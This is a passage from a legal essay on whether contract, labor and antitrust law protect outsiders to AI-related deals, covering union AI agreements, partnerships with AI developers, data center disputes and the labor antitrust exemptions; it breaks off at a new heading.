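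Hoffman and Hwang admit that such cases are few and that other courts have ruled the opposite way. In 1916 a Massachusetts court gave no weight to a builder's well-founded fear that the grandstand he had agreed to build would injure the people who sat on it. Judge Beach, dissenting in Hanford's case, thought medical officials should decide in advance whether a gathering was dangerous, rather than a jury afterwards. Most judges have been closer to Beach's view. In a study by David Adam Friedman that Hoffman and Hwang cite, challenges to a contract succeeded nearly twice as often when they relied on a statute or regulation as when they appealed to public policy in general.

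Most AI deals don't resemble the baby show in Hanford's case. The harm to small publishers, for example, is financial and was foreseeable when the contract was signed. A closer parallel would be a developer that promises to deliver a model by a certain date and then finds that the model could help an amateur make a pathogen. If the developer withheld the model and the customer sued, Hanford's case would be a useful precedent. But if both still wanted the delivery, neither would bring the contract before a judge.

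### Suing for the harm itself

Someone who knowingly and improperly gets another person to break a contract commits the tort of interference. This tort rarely helps the competitors of a company that signs an AI deal. Readers who stop visiting a small publisher's website break no contract with it, and the nonunion contractor had no contract for the Saline job. The law gives some protection to business a person expected to get, but it doesn't treat ordinary competition as improper.

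Negligence means failing to take reasonable care. Courts judge this by weighing how likely and how severe the foreseeable harm was against the burden of preventing it. The duty ordinarily applies to conduct that creates a risk of physical harm, and courts are reluctant to extend it to purely financial losses. A Saline resident hit by a construction truck could sue the driver regardless of what OpenAI and the unions had signed.

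Parella wants to apply the law of negligence to the making of contracts. She argues that the signatories know what risks they are creating, can refuse them or draft terms to reduce them, have legal remedies if things go wrong, and expect a profit. Outsiders usually have none of these advantages. Her proposed "duty to contract" would require companies to consider outsiders' interests whenever carrying out a contract put those outsiders at risk.

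Suppose an AI developer hires a firm whose employees label violent videos, at a price and on a deadline that require each of them to watch for ten hours a day. Parella would have the two companies assess how badly this might hurt the employees and whether different terms would help. Shorter shifts and paid counseling might, so the companies should rewrite the contract. If no terms could make the work reasonably safe, they should drop the deal. If the danger were slight and redrafting would do little, they could leave the contract alone. Companies that ignored a serious risk could be liable, but only for the kinds of harm that made the contract risky. This rule would have helped the workers who sued Wal-Mart, because they could have complained about the prices and deadlines without having to identify a broken promise.

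Parella's proposal becomes harder to defend as it covers more kinds of harm. In *Protecting Third Parties in Contracts* (2021), she limited the duty to foreseeable physical harm, which excludes most losses from AI deals. The 2022 version refers simply to harm, and its example of a social media company that shares users' data includes financial losses. This broader duty would protect many more outsiders, but it goes beyond the negligence rule she says she is restoring. Taken literally, it could also let a bakery sue over a contract that gave its rival cheaper flour. Parella calls better contracts a "second-best solution" to the data problem, after regulation.

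### Reading a contract with outsiders in mind

Ben-Shahar, Hoffman and Hwang (2023), in *Nonparty Interests in Contract Law*, defend a milder approach. Judges normally interpret an unclear contract by asking what the signatories wanted. Ben-Shahar and colleagues found many cases in which judges also considered outsiders, although no statute required it and the signatories were free to write different terms. The paper calls these rules "nonparty defaults". For example, judges read liability insurance broadly so that there is money for accident victims. A Delaware court ordered a company to complete a merger instead of merely paying damages, partly because of how the outcome would affect workers and communities.

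Bagchi (2015), in *Other People's Contracts*, had already proposed that judges interpret ambiguous terms to avoid harming third parties. This may also suit judges better than openly refusing enforcement. Zamir (2020), reviewing Hoffman and Hwang's essay in *Jotwell*, observed that judges often reach a sensible result indirectly, which lets them play down their role in it.

Some scholars think judges should not use contract law to protect outsiders. Schwartz and Scott (2003), in *Contract Theory and the Limits of Contract Law*, argue that the law of business contracts should help firms maximize their joint gains and "do nothing else". They agree that firms sometimes pollute or keep competitors out of a market, but they leave those externalities to environmental and antitrust law. They also doubt that defaults change much, because firms that dislike a default will contract around it for slightly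 higher legal fees.

A newer version of the argument, Schwartz and Sepe's *Deregulating Contracts* (2026), calls judges "inexpert regulators". Its main example is a 1985 opinion by Richard Posner, a judge famous for his knowledge of economics. Lake River had agreed to bag a mineral for Carborundum, which guaranteed at least 22,500 tons over three years. Carborundum sent only 12,000 tons, and Lake River demanded $241,000 for the rest. Posner refused to award it. He considered it a penalty, which American courts don't enforce, because Lake River would have been paid for the remaining bagging without the expense of doing it.

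Schwartz and Sepe think Posner mistook a guaranteed minimum for the amount the companies expected to trade. Suppose a buyer and a seller expect to trade 100 units at $20 each, the seller could get only $10 elsewhere, and the buyer guarantees to pay for at least 50. If the buyer quits after 30 units, ordinary damages are $10 on each of the other 70, or $700. Under the guarantee, the buyer owes $20 on each of the 20 units needed to reach the minimum, or $400. A clause that looks like a penalty can therefore give the seller less than ordinary damages would.

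This is a good reason for judges to be modest about a bargain between two companies, since each company had an incentive to get the terms right. It is a weaker reason to ignore outsiders, because the companies may fully understand the harm to outsiders and have no incentive to prevent it. But a judge who misunderstands the companies in the courtroom may understand absent outsiders no better. Schwartz and Scott also limit their theory to contracts between firms. It would cover a developer's licence from a publishing company, but they did not design it for agreements with unions or governments.

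### An exclusive licence

Suppose a medical publisher owns 80 years of case reports, in which doctors describe individual patients. An AI developer pays $20 million for a ten-year exclusive right to use the archive "for artificial intelligence". A rival developer wants to train a competing medical model on the reports. A university team wants to search them with its own software for drug side effects that doctors overlooked.

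Neither the rival nor the university can sue as a beneficiary, because the signatories promised them nothing. Their negligence claims would probably fail too, since the rival has lost only possible sales and the university only a research project. The university would have a good claim for interference with contract if the publisher had already agreed to give it access and the developer, knowing this, had persuaded the publisher to break that agreement.

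Public policy becomes relevant if the publisher lets the university in anyway and the developer sues. With no statute on the university's side, the developer would probably win. But if a deadly new disease appeared and the archive had the only good descriptions of similar cases, Hanford's case would support the publisher in opening it to researchers, because keeping the promise would then endanger lives. The researchers could not use that argument to get in if the publisher preferred to keep its promise.

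A court could help the university even without an emergency. The phrase "for artificial intelligence" might not cover software that looks for patterns in case reports, and a judge who cared about outsiders could decide that it doesn't. Or the judge could make the publisher pay damages without ordering it to shut the researchers out. A generous reading would do little for the rival, because the developer plainly paid to prevent the training of competing models.

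Schwartz and Scott have the better argument about the rival. The developer may have spent millions scanning and correcting the reports, and might not have done so if a competitor could use them the next day. A judge in a contract case is badly placed to decide whether the ten-year term gives the developer a fair time to recover that money or is an attempt to keep others out of the market. Antitrust officials can at least demand documents from the whole industry.

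Schwartz and Scott's argument is less convincing when applied to the university, which doesn't compete with the developer and may have no antitrust claim. They can ignore externalities in contract law only because they expect some other law to deal with them, and here there may be none. Letting the university search the archive would also take few customers, if any, from the developer.

That generous reading might work only once. Ben-Shahar and colleagues found that many nonparty defaults survive even though the signatories could write around them, but a developer with $20 million at stake has good lawyers, who would probably add "including academic research" to its next licence. The university would then need a statute or a publisher willing to insist on an exception.

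## Whom a union speaks for when it signs with an AI company

Contract law seldom binds people to a deal they did not sign, but American labor law often does. Under exclusive representation, a union's contract governs even the workers in the bargaining unit who voted against the union or never joined it. If the union agrees that the employer may use AI to monitor phone calls, a nonmember in the call center must accept it too. In exchange, the law requires the union to treat her fairly, though it does not require the union to consider anyone outside the unit.

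### What a union owes the people it can bind

In 1941 the Brotherhood of Locomotive Firemen and Enginemen agreed with a group of southeastern railroads that Black men could hold no more than half of the firemen's jobs in each class of service. White men would fill every vacancy until the railroads reached that limit. The union represented all the firemen on the Louisville & Nashville Railroad because the white majority had chosen it. It did not admit Black members and did not tell the Black firemen about the agreement before it took effect.

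A Black fireman named Steele had one of the better passenger runs. According to his complaint, the union and the railroad declared the jobs on that run vacant and gave them to white men with less seniority. He spent 16 days out of work and then got harder, worse-paid assignments. Alabama's highest court rejected his suit because it thought the Railway Labor Act gave the union power over the whole craft without any duty to protect a minority.

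The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Steele v. Louisville & Nashville Railroad Co.* (1944). The Court compared the union to a legislature because the union could create or destroy the rights of people who had never consented to its authority. Black firemen could not choose another representative or bargain for themselves, so the union had to represent them "fairly, impartially, and in good faith", and where necessary give nonmembers notice of its proposals and a chance to be heard. But the Court let the union keep choosing its own members, so it could still bind men who had no vote in it. Congress barred unions from excluding people by race in 1964.

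Courts soon applied this duty of fair representation to unions outside the railroads, and Benjamin Owens's case set the modern test. Owens, who had high blood pressure, did heavy work at a Swift meatpacking plant in Kansas City. Two outside doctors judged him fit but the company's doctor did not, and Swift dismissed him in January 1960. His union pursued a grievance and paid for a new medical examination. When it went against him, the union's board voted not to take the case to arbitration, the last step in the procedure. Owens sued, and a jury awarded him punitive damages and $7,000 in compensation.

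In *Vaca v. Sipes* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the award. Even if Swift had no right to fire Owens, the union had breached its duty only if its conduct toward him was "arbitrary, discriminatory or in bad faith". An honest decision that the medical evidence was too weak did not breach that duty. The Court accepted that collective bargaining puts the interests of the group above those of any one employee.

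Later Supreme Court cases kept a breach hard to prove. In *Motor Coach Employees v. Lockridge* (1971), the Court found that a worker had not proved a breach, which required substantial evidence of fraud, deceit or dishonesty. In *Air Line Pilots v. O'Neill* (1991), it applied the *Vaca* test to contract negotiations and ruled against pilots who objected to the terms on which their union had ended a strike. A court has to judge a union by the facts and the law at the time, so a bargain that turns out badly is not a breach for that reason alone. Three cases are too few to show how often workers win, but they show how much a worker has to prove.

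Suppose a newspaper's union represents 60 reporters and 10 copy editors, and it lets the paper use AI for copy-editing in exchange for a raise for the reporters. The copy editors lose their jobs. They probably have no claim if the union's officers honestly believed they could not have saved those jobs. But they would have a good claim if the officers had given up the jobs because most of the copy editors refused to join the union.

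Copy editors at another newspaper would have no claim in either case. In *Steele* the Court derived the duty from the union's statutory power over the people it represents. A union has no such power over workers at another company or a household beside a data center, so it owes them no duty under this rule.

### Contracts with employers that use AI

Some unions have written rules about AI into their collective agreements, which arbitrators can enforce. One of the first such agreements was at ZeniMax Media, a video game company that Microsoft owns. Microsoft sells AI products, but it signed this contract as an employer. Purifoy (2023), in *Microsoft AI Deal With AFL-CIO Is Step to Broader Standards*, reported that Microsoft had to tell the Communications Workers of America (CWA) whenever AI or other automation might affect its members' work, and to negotiate over the effects if the union asked.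 The union can bargain over these effects, but it can't veto the technology.

Rules that stop short of a veto can still matter if a union can enforce them. Journalists at Politico went to arbitration after management introduced AI tools without following the safeguards in their contract. CWA's *It's in Your Contract* reports that they won, and Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* reports that management dismantled the tools.

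Hollywood's unions negotiated new contracts with the studios in 2026. Under the writers' contract, a studio must notify the union in writing when it licenses scripts to another company to train a commercial AI system. The union can then discuss the licence and any payment for writers, according to the law firm Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*. The directors won similar disclosure, authority over AI-generated footage, and a training program that the studios pay for.

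The contract of the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, has detailed rules on consent and payment for digital replicas of performers. Producers must bargain with the union before casting an AI-generated performer in a role that a human would otherwise play. They may use such performers only if the performers bring "significant additional value" compared with a live actor, according to Adamson, writing for the labor-law blog OnLabor.

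More than 90% of the actors who voted approved the contract, but only 19.8% of the members voted, Adamson reports. About 18% of the membership, or slightly more, therefore voted for it. The low turnout is weak evidence of consent to terms that will govern a whole profession for four years, though it may mean that most members were content, since actors who feared for their jobs had a strong reason to vote no. Still, every member could vote, unlike people outside the union.

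Kaiser Permanente, a nonprofit that provides health care and insurance to 12.9 million people, negotiated with the Alliance of Health Care Unions over AI as part of a broader agreement they reached in 2025. Kochan, Kelly and Minster observed the talks on AI, which took more than 150 hours, and described them in *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (2026). The two sides disagreed most about when to involve workers. The unions wanted a say from the moment someone identified a problem that AI might solve. Managers doubted this was feasible, because some plans were confidential and many parts of Kaiser made decisions about technology.

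They settled on a national task force with five members from each side. It will learn about planned systems, raise concerns and make recommendations, but it has no veto. More than 3,500 existing teams of frontline staff and managers will also suggest uses for AI. Kochan and colleagues praise the result, but Kochan had presented both sides with a plan for involving workers in decisions about AI before the talks began.

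The Alliance represents about 62,000 of Kaiser's more than 240,000 employees. Since the task force will oversee technology that Kaiser introduces across several regions, its advice may change the work of people the Alliance does not represent. Patients have even less of a voice, because every negotiator represented either labor or management. The negotiators did discuss patients' data and some communities' distrust of health care.

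### Partnerships with AI developers

Unions also sign agreements with AI developers that employ few or none of their members. These agreements usually offer training and cooperation on public policy, and they don't set wages.

Microsoft and the AFL-CIO, a federation of American unions, announced a partnership on AI in December 2023. Microsoft promised training for workers, and the two agreed to work together on legislation. The partnership also included a template for neutrality agreements, in which a company promises not to take sides when its employees try to form a union. The template could help Microsoft's employees, but few of the federation's millions of members worked there.

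In 2025 Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the American Federation of Teachers $23 million for an AI training center in New York City. The union's president, Randi Weingarten, argued that teachers should be in charge of how schools use AI. According to Truthout's *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI*, Lois Weiner, a writer and teacher union activist, objected that leaders had made the decision "without informed debate with union members" and that the union also had a moral responsibility to children and their communities.

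A teacher who agrees with Weiner would have trouble taking that complaint to court. The union did not use its legal power over her pay or working conditions when it accepted the money, so the duty of fair representation probably doesn't apply. She would have to raise it in the union's elections, where pupils and parents can't vote.

OpenAI committed a much smaller sum to its March 2026 partnership with the building trades, $1.5 million over five years, according to Axios' *OpenAI bets on union labor to scale AI infrastructure* (2026). The unions and their contractors already spend more than $2.5 billion a year on training, NABTU reported in the same announcement, so OpenAI's $300,000 a year would cover roughly one hour of that spending, averaged around the clock.

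The unions presumably cared more about the work. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told Axios that the company would need 20% more tradespeople than there were at the time to reach its goal of 10 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2030. OpenAI and NABTU's joint announcement did not list the effect of OpenAI's models on other people's jobs among the subjects for cooperation.

The partnership soon led to an enforceable contract for some workers. NABTU announced in April that contractors would build The Barn in Michigan under the National Maintenance Agreement, a standing contract between construction unions and contractors. People who work on the site will have contractual rights and unions that owe them fair representation. The deal provides neither to office workers who use the models that run there or lose work to them.

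### The dispute over data centers

Construction workers have a lot to gain from the AI boom. *Union electricians welcome data center boom* (Hsu, 2026) reports that Jimmy Herrera, a fourth-year apprentice electrician in northern Virginia, earns $43 an hour and recently went up to 60 hours a week. With overtime at one and a half to two times his usual rate, he would make about $3,000 to $3,400 a week before tax. Data centers provide close to half of the work for his union local, IBEW Local 26.

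Other work is harder to find. Private nonresidential construction spending, leaving out data centers, fell nearly 8% in the year to June 2026, according to Mills Rodrigo. Some electricians still dislike the jobs. Andres Gutierrez, a union steward who worked 58-hour weeks on an Amazon data center in California, told Labor Notes that crews were so crowded that they yelled at each other to move ladders. (The magazine changed his name to protect him.)

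Office workers have more to fear. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who announced the partnership with the building trades, predicted in 2019 that whole classes of jobs would disappear, though he tempered his predictions in May 2026. Several other decisions must follow a building contract before anyone is laid off, but an office workers' union still has an obvious reason to want fewer data centers.

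In May 2026, the electricians' union, the IBEW, urged its roughly 900,000 members to lobby Congress against a moratorium on data center construction, Bloomberg Law reported. In August, Don Slaiman, the political coordinator of Local 26, defended data centers in the *New York Times*. He called them the best opportunity in generations for blue-collar workers and warned that if unions refused the work, it would move to states with weaker unions. Tyler Turner, the president of the Office and Professional Employees International Union, replied in the *Guardian* in September that all of labor should oppose data centers because of the technology they make possible.

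Turner's objection applies better to some data centers than to others. Hsu reports that most of the data centers Local 26 has built are for things like cloud storage, banking and streaming. The union now has a $100 billion AI project coming up in southern Virginia.

Slaiman's warning also depends on where the work can go. Labor Notes reports that five states have suspended approvals for new data centers and 14 more are considering it. Companies with fewer places to build have more reason to accept a union's demands. The magazine also reports that a few senior construction union officers have begun to compromise with opponents of the projects.

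Other unions are divided too. The flight attendants' president, Sara Nelson, wants a slowdown, but her union has not endorsed the moratorium bill in Congress that the nurses' union supports. Weingarten said the teachers' federation did not support a moratorium and was deferring to the AFL-CIO, although the federation's affiliate for university professors had endorsed one. In June the AFL-CIO adopted a resolution that developers should build data centers with union labor, pay their share of energy and water costs, and accept further limits on AI in the workplace. Nelson said the resolution did not go far enough and called for a meeting of all the unions to discuss how AI affects each of them.

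Slaiman and Turner disagree about whom a union exists to serve. Prindle Institute (2026) describes a tradition in which an electrician and a software developer belong to one exploited class, because both have to sell their labor, so their unions should stand together. On the narrower view, electricians pay dues so that their union will find and protect work for them. American law fits the narrower view, since the IBEW owes no legal duty to a clerk in another union. Officers who gave up their members' jobs for her sake might also lose the next election.

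The electricians' position can still harm the clerk. Levy (2026) reported in *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers* that unions opposed a statewide moratorium in Maine, stricter standards for data centers in Illinois and an attempt to end a tax exemption in Virginia. Such laws affect everyone in those states. Katie Muth, a Democratic state senator in Pennsylvania, told him that she struggled to find support in her own party for regulating data centers because unions backed a weaker bill.

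Her experience also weakens the argument of the plumbers' leader, Mark McManus, that data centers would be built whatever the unions did. A refusal to work on them might not stop construction, but companies value unions for their political help as well as their labor. Mike Monroe, NABTU's chief of staff, told Bloomberg Law that part of what unions offer is how they engage the community, and that "it's helpful to have us in the room."

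### Do other employers copy the terms?

Unions argue that their agreements also help people who did not negotiate them, because others copy the terms. Purifoy reported that Rebecca Givan, a labor scholar at Rutgers, predicted in 2023 that employers in several industries might adopt any standards Microsoft and the AFL-CIO developed. Three years later, there is good evidence that unionized employers copy terms from one another, but little evidence that the practice has spread further.

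After the ZeniMax agreement, unions won AI notice clauses in other contracts at Microsoft, according to CWA. CWA also circulates model language to its local negotiators. By its count, its affiliate for journalists, the NewsGuild, has AI terms in 58 contracts. The NewsGuild's president, Jon Schleuss, told Axios in July 2026 that the number was 85 to 90. They may have counted differently, or the number may have grown, but either figure suggests the terms spread quickly within one union.

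In Hollywood, the writers' and directors' unions both won a requirement that studios disclose when they license work for AI training, and both bargain with the same association of studios. An employer that has accepted a clause from one union can more easily accept it from the next. But a game studio with no union may not offer its staff the same terms.

Unions represent only 11.2% of American workers, 4.4% of those in computer occupations and 1.1% of those in finance, Axios reports. Contract terms therefore have little direct effect in many of the offices that worry Turner. A union that tried to make one employer impose its AI rules on other companies could also face antitrust challenges.

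Legislation could extend the terms more widely. In Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* (2026), Anne Lofaso, a law professor at the University of Cincinnati, says that gains in union contracts tend to create political pressure to give other workers the same rights. Digital replicas may be an example. The actors won a right to consent and payment in 2023, and in March 2026 President Trump's AI plan asked Congress to ban the unauthorized use of people's digital likenesses. But the similarity doesn't prove that the contract inspired the plan, and the ban would protect people only if it became law.

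Weingarten, whose union has its own AI partnership, told Bloomberg Government that without a law, unions have to work "contract by contract, court by court." Only about a tenth of American workers have a union contract. One proposed answer is sector-wide bargaining, which would extend an agreement to employers that did not sign it.

Partnerships between unions and AI companies have spread. Weingarten said the idea for the teachers' academy came from Microsoft's partnership with the AFL-CIO, according to Truthout. A month after OpenAI's deal with the building trades, the same unions joined Microsoft to offer construction workers free AI courses, according to Axios' *Microsoft partners with construction unions on AI boom* (2026). Meta signed with them in August. OpenAI also describes an agreement with the building trades for a planned campus in Ohio. These deals give construction workers more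 jobs and training, but they have not yet set a pattern of protecting workers whom AI might replace.

### Whether a partial voice helps outsiders

Unions can also reply that a partial voice is better than none. Schleuss told Axios, "Without a contract and without a union, you have no say." This argument is convincing for contracts with employers. When the journalists at Politico got rid of a faulty AI tool, they took nothing from journalists elsewhere, and their readers probably benefited. Even the Kaiser task force, which can only make recommendations, gives 62,000 people a new way to object.

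The reply works less well for partnerships, because a union can use its influence against people who have none. For example, an alliance of developers and construction unions is campaigning against moratoriums. Michael Coleman, the president of the sheet metal workers' union, said that "American workers and communities should have a seat at the table," according to Nichols. All the backers Nichols names are companies or unions. Residents who want a moratorium would have been better off without the campaign.

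Unions can still win something for outsiders if they ask for it. Rob Bair, who leads Pennsylvania's building trades council, told Levy that communities should demand changes to a project or millions of dollars for schools instead of refusing it. The AFL-CIO's demand that tech companies pay their share of energy and water costs would also help nonunion households. But unions worked against an Illinois proposal to make data centers supply their own energy, which might have protected other electricity customers.

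## How antitrust law limits union deals that reach outsiders

Contract law gives most outsiders no claim, and labor law protects only the workers a union represents. Antitrust law looks more promising, because it exists to stop private agreements that harm the public. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade", and a business that loses money because of such an agreement can sue for three times its loss.

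A union, however, is a combination of this kind. Five electricians who agree not to work for less than $50 an hour are competitors fixing a price, just as five bakeries would be if they agreed to charge at least $5 a loaf. Unions operate lawfully only because Congress and the courts have exempted much of what they do. An outsider who objects to a union's deal must therefore show that the deal falls outside the exemptions before arguing that it does harm.

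### How unions became exempt

At first, judges made no exception to antitrust law for unions. In 1908, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a hatters' union had created an illegal combination by promoting a nationwide boycott of a factory's hats in order to organize the factory (*Labor-Antitrust-Union Held to Forfeit Exemption from Sherman Anti-Trust Act*, a 1966 note in the *San Diego Law Review*). Unions were the defendants in 12 of the first 13 successful suits under the Sherman Act, according to the *Enforcement Policy Statement on Exemption of Protected Labor Activity by Workers* (2025) from the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law.

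Congress responded with the Clayton Act of 1914, which declared that human labor "is not a commodity" and protected strikes, boycotts and other ordinary union activities. In 1921 the Court held that this protection covered workers only in disputes with their own employer, so machinists in New York could not boycott printing presses from a nonunion factory in Michigan. Congress tried again in 1932 with the Norris-LaGuardia Act, which stopped federal judges from issuing injunctions in most labor disputes, whether or not the dispute was between an employer and its own employees.

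The statutory labor exemption took its modern form in *United States v. Hutcheson* (1941). Carpenters and machinists disagreed over which of them would do certain work for a brewery. The carpenters refused to work, picketed the brewery and urged people not to buy its beer, and federal prosecutors charged them with a crime. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that they had committed none. A union is exempt as long as it acts in its own interest and does not combine with "non-labor groups". If it does both, judges may not ask whether its aims are wise, right or selfish. The Sherman Act therefore gave the brewery no remedy, even though the dispute was between two unions.

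Antitrust law sometimes treats a business as a labor group. Actors' Equity, the union for stage actors, allowed its members to use only agents it had licensed, and barred those agents from taking a commission on the minimum wage. If the minimum were $1,000 a week and an agent took 10%, the actor would earn $900, so the union could not defend the minimum without controlling commissions. Some agents sued. In *H.A. Artists v. Actors' Equity* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the licensing rules were exempt from antitrust law because the agents were a labor group and the union had made no deal with the theater producers. The Court did not exempt the license fees. The union charged each agent $200 for a first license and $60 a year afterward, put the money in its general treasury, and could not explain why its rules required the fees.

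### When a union makes a deal with a company

The statutory antitrust exemption cannot cover collective agreements, because every one is made between a union and an employer. Yet federal law requires employers and unions to bargain over wages, hours and working conditions, and it would make little sense to punish them for agreeing. The courts therefore created the nonstatutory labor exemption, which protects some agreements reached through collective bargaining. The U.S. Supreme Court worked out its limits in cases where companies sued over agreements they were not party to.

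One of the first cases concerned the electricians' union in New York City. According to *Allen-Bradley Company v. Local Union #3*, from Encyclopedia.com, local manufacturers of electrical equipment agreed to hire only union members, and the union promised to strike against or boycott any contractor who installed equipment from elsewhere. Eleven outside manufacturers sued. The arrangement raised costs for contractors, builders and ultimately the whole community, according to the federal trial court in Manhattan in *Allen Bradley Co. v. Local Union No. 3* (S.D.N.Y. 1941).

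In *Allen Bradley Co. v. Electrical Workers* (1945), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a union may not help businesses monopolize a market, even if its own members earn more as a result. But the Court limited the injunction to what the union did together with the businesses. If the union had refused on its own to install outside equipment, it would have been exempt, even though outside manufacturers might have lost just as many sales. The exemption therefore depends partly on who took part in a restraint, not only on how much harm it did.

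The next important case came from the coal industry, where the trustees of the mine workers' welfare fund sued a small company, Phillips Brothers, for about $55,000 in unpaid contributions. Phillips replied that the union and the large coal companies had conspired to drive small ones out of business. It alleged that the union had agreed not to oppose machines that would eliminate many miners' jobs. In return, wages would rise with productivity, and the union would demand those wages from every company, including those without the machines to afford them. If a mechanized mine needs half an hour of labor for each ton of coal and a small mine needs two hours, a raise of $1 an hour costs the mechanized mine 50 cents a ton and the small one $2. A jury awarded Phillips $90,000, which was tripled under antitrust law.

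In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the award because the trial judge had wrongly instructed the jury about lobbying. But it held that the wage agreement Phillips described, if proved, was not exempt from antitrust law. A union may sign a contract with one group of employers and then decide for itself to demand the same wages from others, but it may not promise the first group that it will. That promise would stop the union from judging in each case whether a strike for uniform wages is worthwhile. The employers also have no right to settle the wages that their competitors pay.

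On the same day, the Court decided a dispute over when Chicago shops could sell meat. The butchers' unions had a contract that closed meat counters at 6 p.m. Jewel Tea, a grocery chain, sold packaged meat that customers picked up themselves in 174 of its 196 stores. It wanted to sell meat later in the evening and signed only because its butchers had voted to strike. Jewel said the rule also harmed customers who found it hard to shop during the day.

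Six justices ruled for the unions in *Meat Cutters v. Jewel Tea* (1965), but they split evenly over the reason. Justice Byron White's group compared how the limit on evening meat sales affected the meat market with how it affected the butchers. The trial judge had found that evening sales would require butchers to work at night or leave their work to less skilled people, so the unions had a direct interest in the closing time. White added that Jewel would have had a strong argument if its stores could have sold meat in the evening without butchers and without taking any work from them, because the rule would then have done little except protect other shops from competition.

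Justice Arthur Goldberg and the justices who joined him would not have made this comparison. He thought Congress wanted to stop judges and juries from deciding whether a union's economic motives were good or bad, so any agreement on a subject the parties had to bargain over should be exempt from antitrust law. He also pointed out that self-service stores employed fewer butchers for the same sales. Helping the older shops survive would save butchers' jobs, which he considered a legitimate aim for a union.

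The decision that matters most for data centers came from a dispute between a plumbers' union in Dallas and Connell, a general contractor. The union asked Connell to hire only subcontractors that had a contract with the union, though it did not represent Connell's employees and did not want to. When Connell refused, the union sent a single picket to a building site, and about 150 workers walked off the job. Connell signed the agreement under protest and sued.

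The U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 in *Connell Construction Co. v. Plumbers* (1975) that the agreement was not exempt from antitrust law. It shut out nonunion firms even if their prices were lower because of efficiency rather than lower pay. It also let the union decide which firms could compete, so the union could have turned away weaker or out-of-town firms. There was no evidence that the union wanted to do either, and its goal of organizing more workers was legal, but the Court objected to the method it used.

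### When employers act together

The nonstatutory labor exemption can also protect employers from antitrust suits by workers. In *Brown v. Pro Football, Inc.* (1996), the NFL clubs wanted to pay every player on a new squad of substitutes $1,000 a week, but the players' union insisted that each player negotiate his own salary. When talks deadlocked, the clubs imposed their plan, and 235 players sued them for fixing wages. A jury awarded the players damages that came to more than $30 million after tripling, but the exemption protected the clubs.

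The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the clubs. Labor law allows a group of employers to impose its last offer after a bargaining deadlock, and antitrust suits would have made it dangerous for them even to discuss that offer with one another. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for eight justices, preferred to let the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces federal labor law, police such talks. He limited the ruling to employers who act during or immediately after bargaining, on a subject they must bargain over, in a way that concerns only the parties to the talks.

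Justice John Paul Stevens dissented. He found it ironic that an exemption courts had made to help workers act together would protect employers who were holding wages down. Outside sports, unions usually want a uniform wage, but here the employers wanted one and the union objected.

*Key Development In The Nonstatutory Labor Exemption To The Antitrust Law* (Cernak, 2026) explains that a trial judge in Colorado went further in February 2026. Two grocery companies, Kroger and Albertsons, were negotiating separately with the same union. Shortly before a strike at Kroger, the union encouraged Kroger's workers to look for jobs at Albertsons and move their prescriptions there. A Kroger executive wrote to ask how Albertsons would respond, and his counterpart replied that Albertsons did not intend to hire the workers or solicit their prescriptions. Others at Albertsons called this exchange an "agreement".

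The judge dismissed the antitrust claim in *Morgan v. Kroger* but called the question close. No one could show him a case that had applied, or refused to apply, the exemption to employers who bargained separately. He distinguished *California v. Safeway*, a 2011 decision in which four grocery companies that had agreed to share profits during a strike lost in court, because profit-sharing affected competition for shoppers, while a refusal to hire affected only competition for workers. This is one trial judge's view, and an appeals court could disagree. If other judges follow it, people on strike could lose their best alternative source of income through an arrangement that neither they nor their union accepted.

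### The test that results

Federal appeals courts have drawn these decisions together, though not all in the same way. The best-known test comes from *Mackey v. National Football League* (1976), and the Ninth Circuit's *Phoenix Electric Company v. National Electrical Contractors Association* (1996) shows how it works. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, exempts an agreement that meets three conditions:

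- It mainly restrains the parties and nobody else.
- It concerns wages, hours or working conditions that the parties must bargain over.
- It results from genuine, arm's-length bargaining.

Phoenix Electric and other nonunion contractors in Oregon had challenged a subsidy paid from a fund to which union electricians contributed 3.5% of their wages. When a unionized contractor competed with nonunion firms for a job, the union could let it base its bid on wages of, say, $15 an hour instead of about $20. If the contractor won, it still paid its workers the full rate and the fund covered the difference. Some nonunion firms lost work, as intended. The court nevertheless found all three conditions met, because anyone could still bid for the same jobs and the subsidy covered only wages.

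If an agreement fails the test, the plaintiff still has to prove that it restrained trade unreasonably and caused a loss. An exempt agreement can cost outsiders a good deal of money without giving them any claim.

### A charge for synthetic performers

Suppose the actors' union and the large studios agree that a studio will pay $1,000 a day into the actors' health plan whenever it replaces an actor with a synthetic performer, an AI-generated character. The outsiders to this deal would be independent producers, the audience and the companies that make synthetic performers. The actual contract, which the actors approved in 2026, restricts synthetic performers in other ways.

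The charge would probably be exempt from antitrust law. The studios paying it agreed to it, unions ordinarily bargain over health plan contributions, and losing roles affects actors at least as directly as night work affected the butchers. The makers of synthetic performers would sell less but could still sell to anyone.

They might reply that a charge on a rival product is a form of price-fixing. The U.S. Supreme Court considered a similar objection in a case about truck drivers, which White discussed in *Jewel Tea*. The union had set a minimum rent for companies to pay drivers who used their own trucks. The Court allowed the minimum, though it looked like a price for trucks, because it protected the wage. Without it, a company could have paid a driver the full union wage and taken part of it back through a low rent.

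The size of the charge therefore matters. If an actor costs $1,200 a day and a synthetic performer costs $200, a daily charge of $1,000 only removes the saving from replacing the actor. A charge of $10,000 would look more like a ban, and the union would need a stronger justification for it. A charge on a computer-generated dragon that no actor would have played is harder to justify because it protects nobody's work. Jewel made the same argument about selling meat without butchers.

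It also matters who gets the money. Actors' Equity lost its licence fees because it could not connect them to its members' wages. That case involved the statutory exemption, but a judge would probably accept payments to displaced actors more readily than payments to the union's treasury. And if the studios wanted the union to promise to impose the charge on independent producers too, the agreement would resemble the coal companies' alleged bargain.

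### One developer's terms for its rivals

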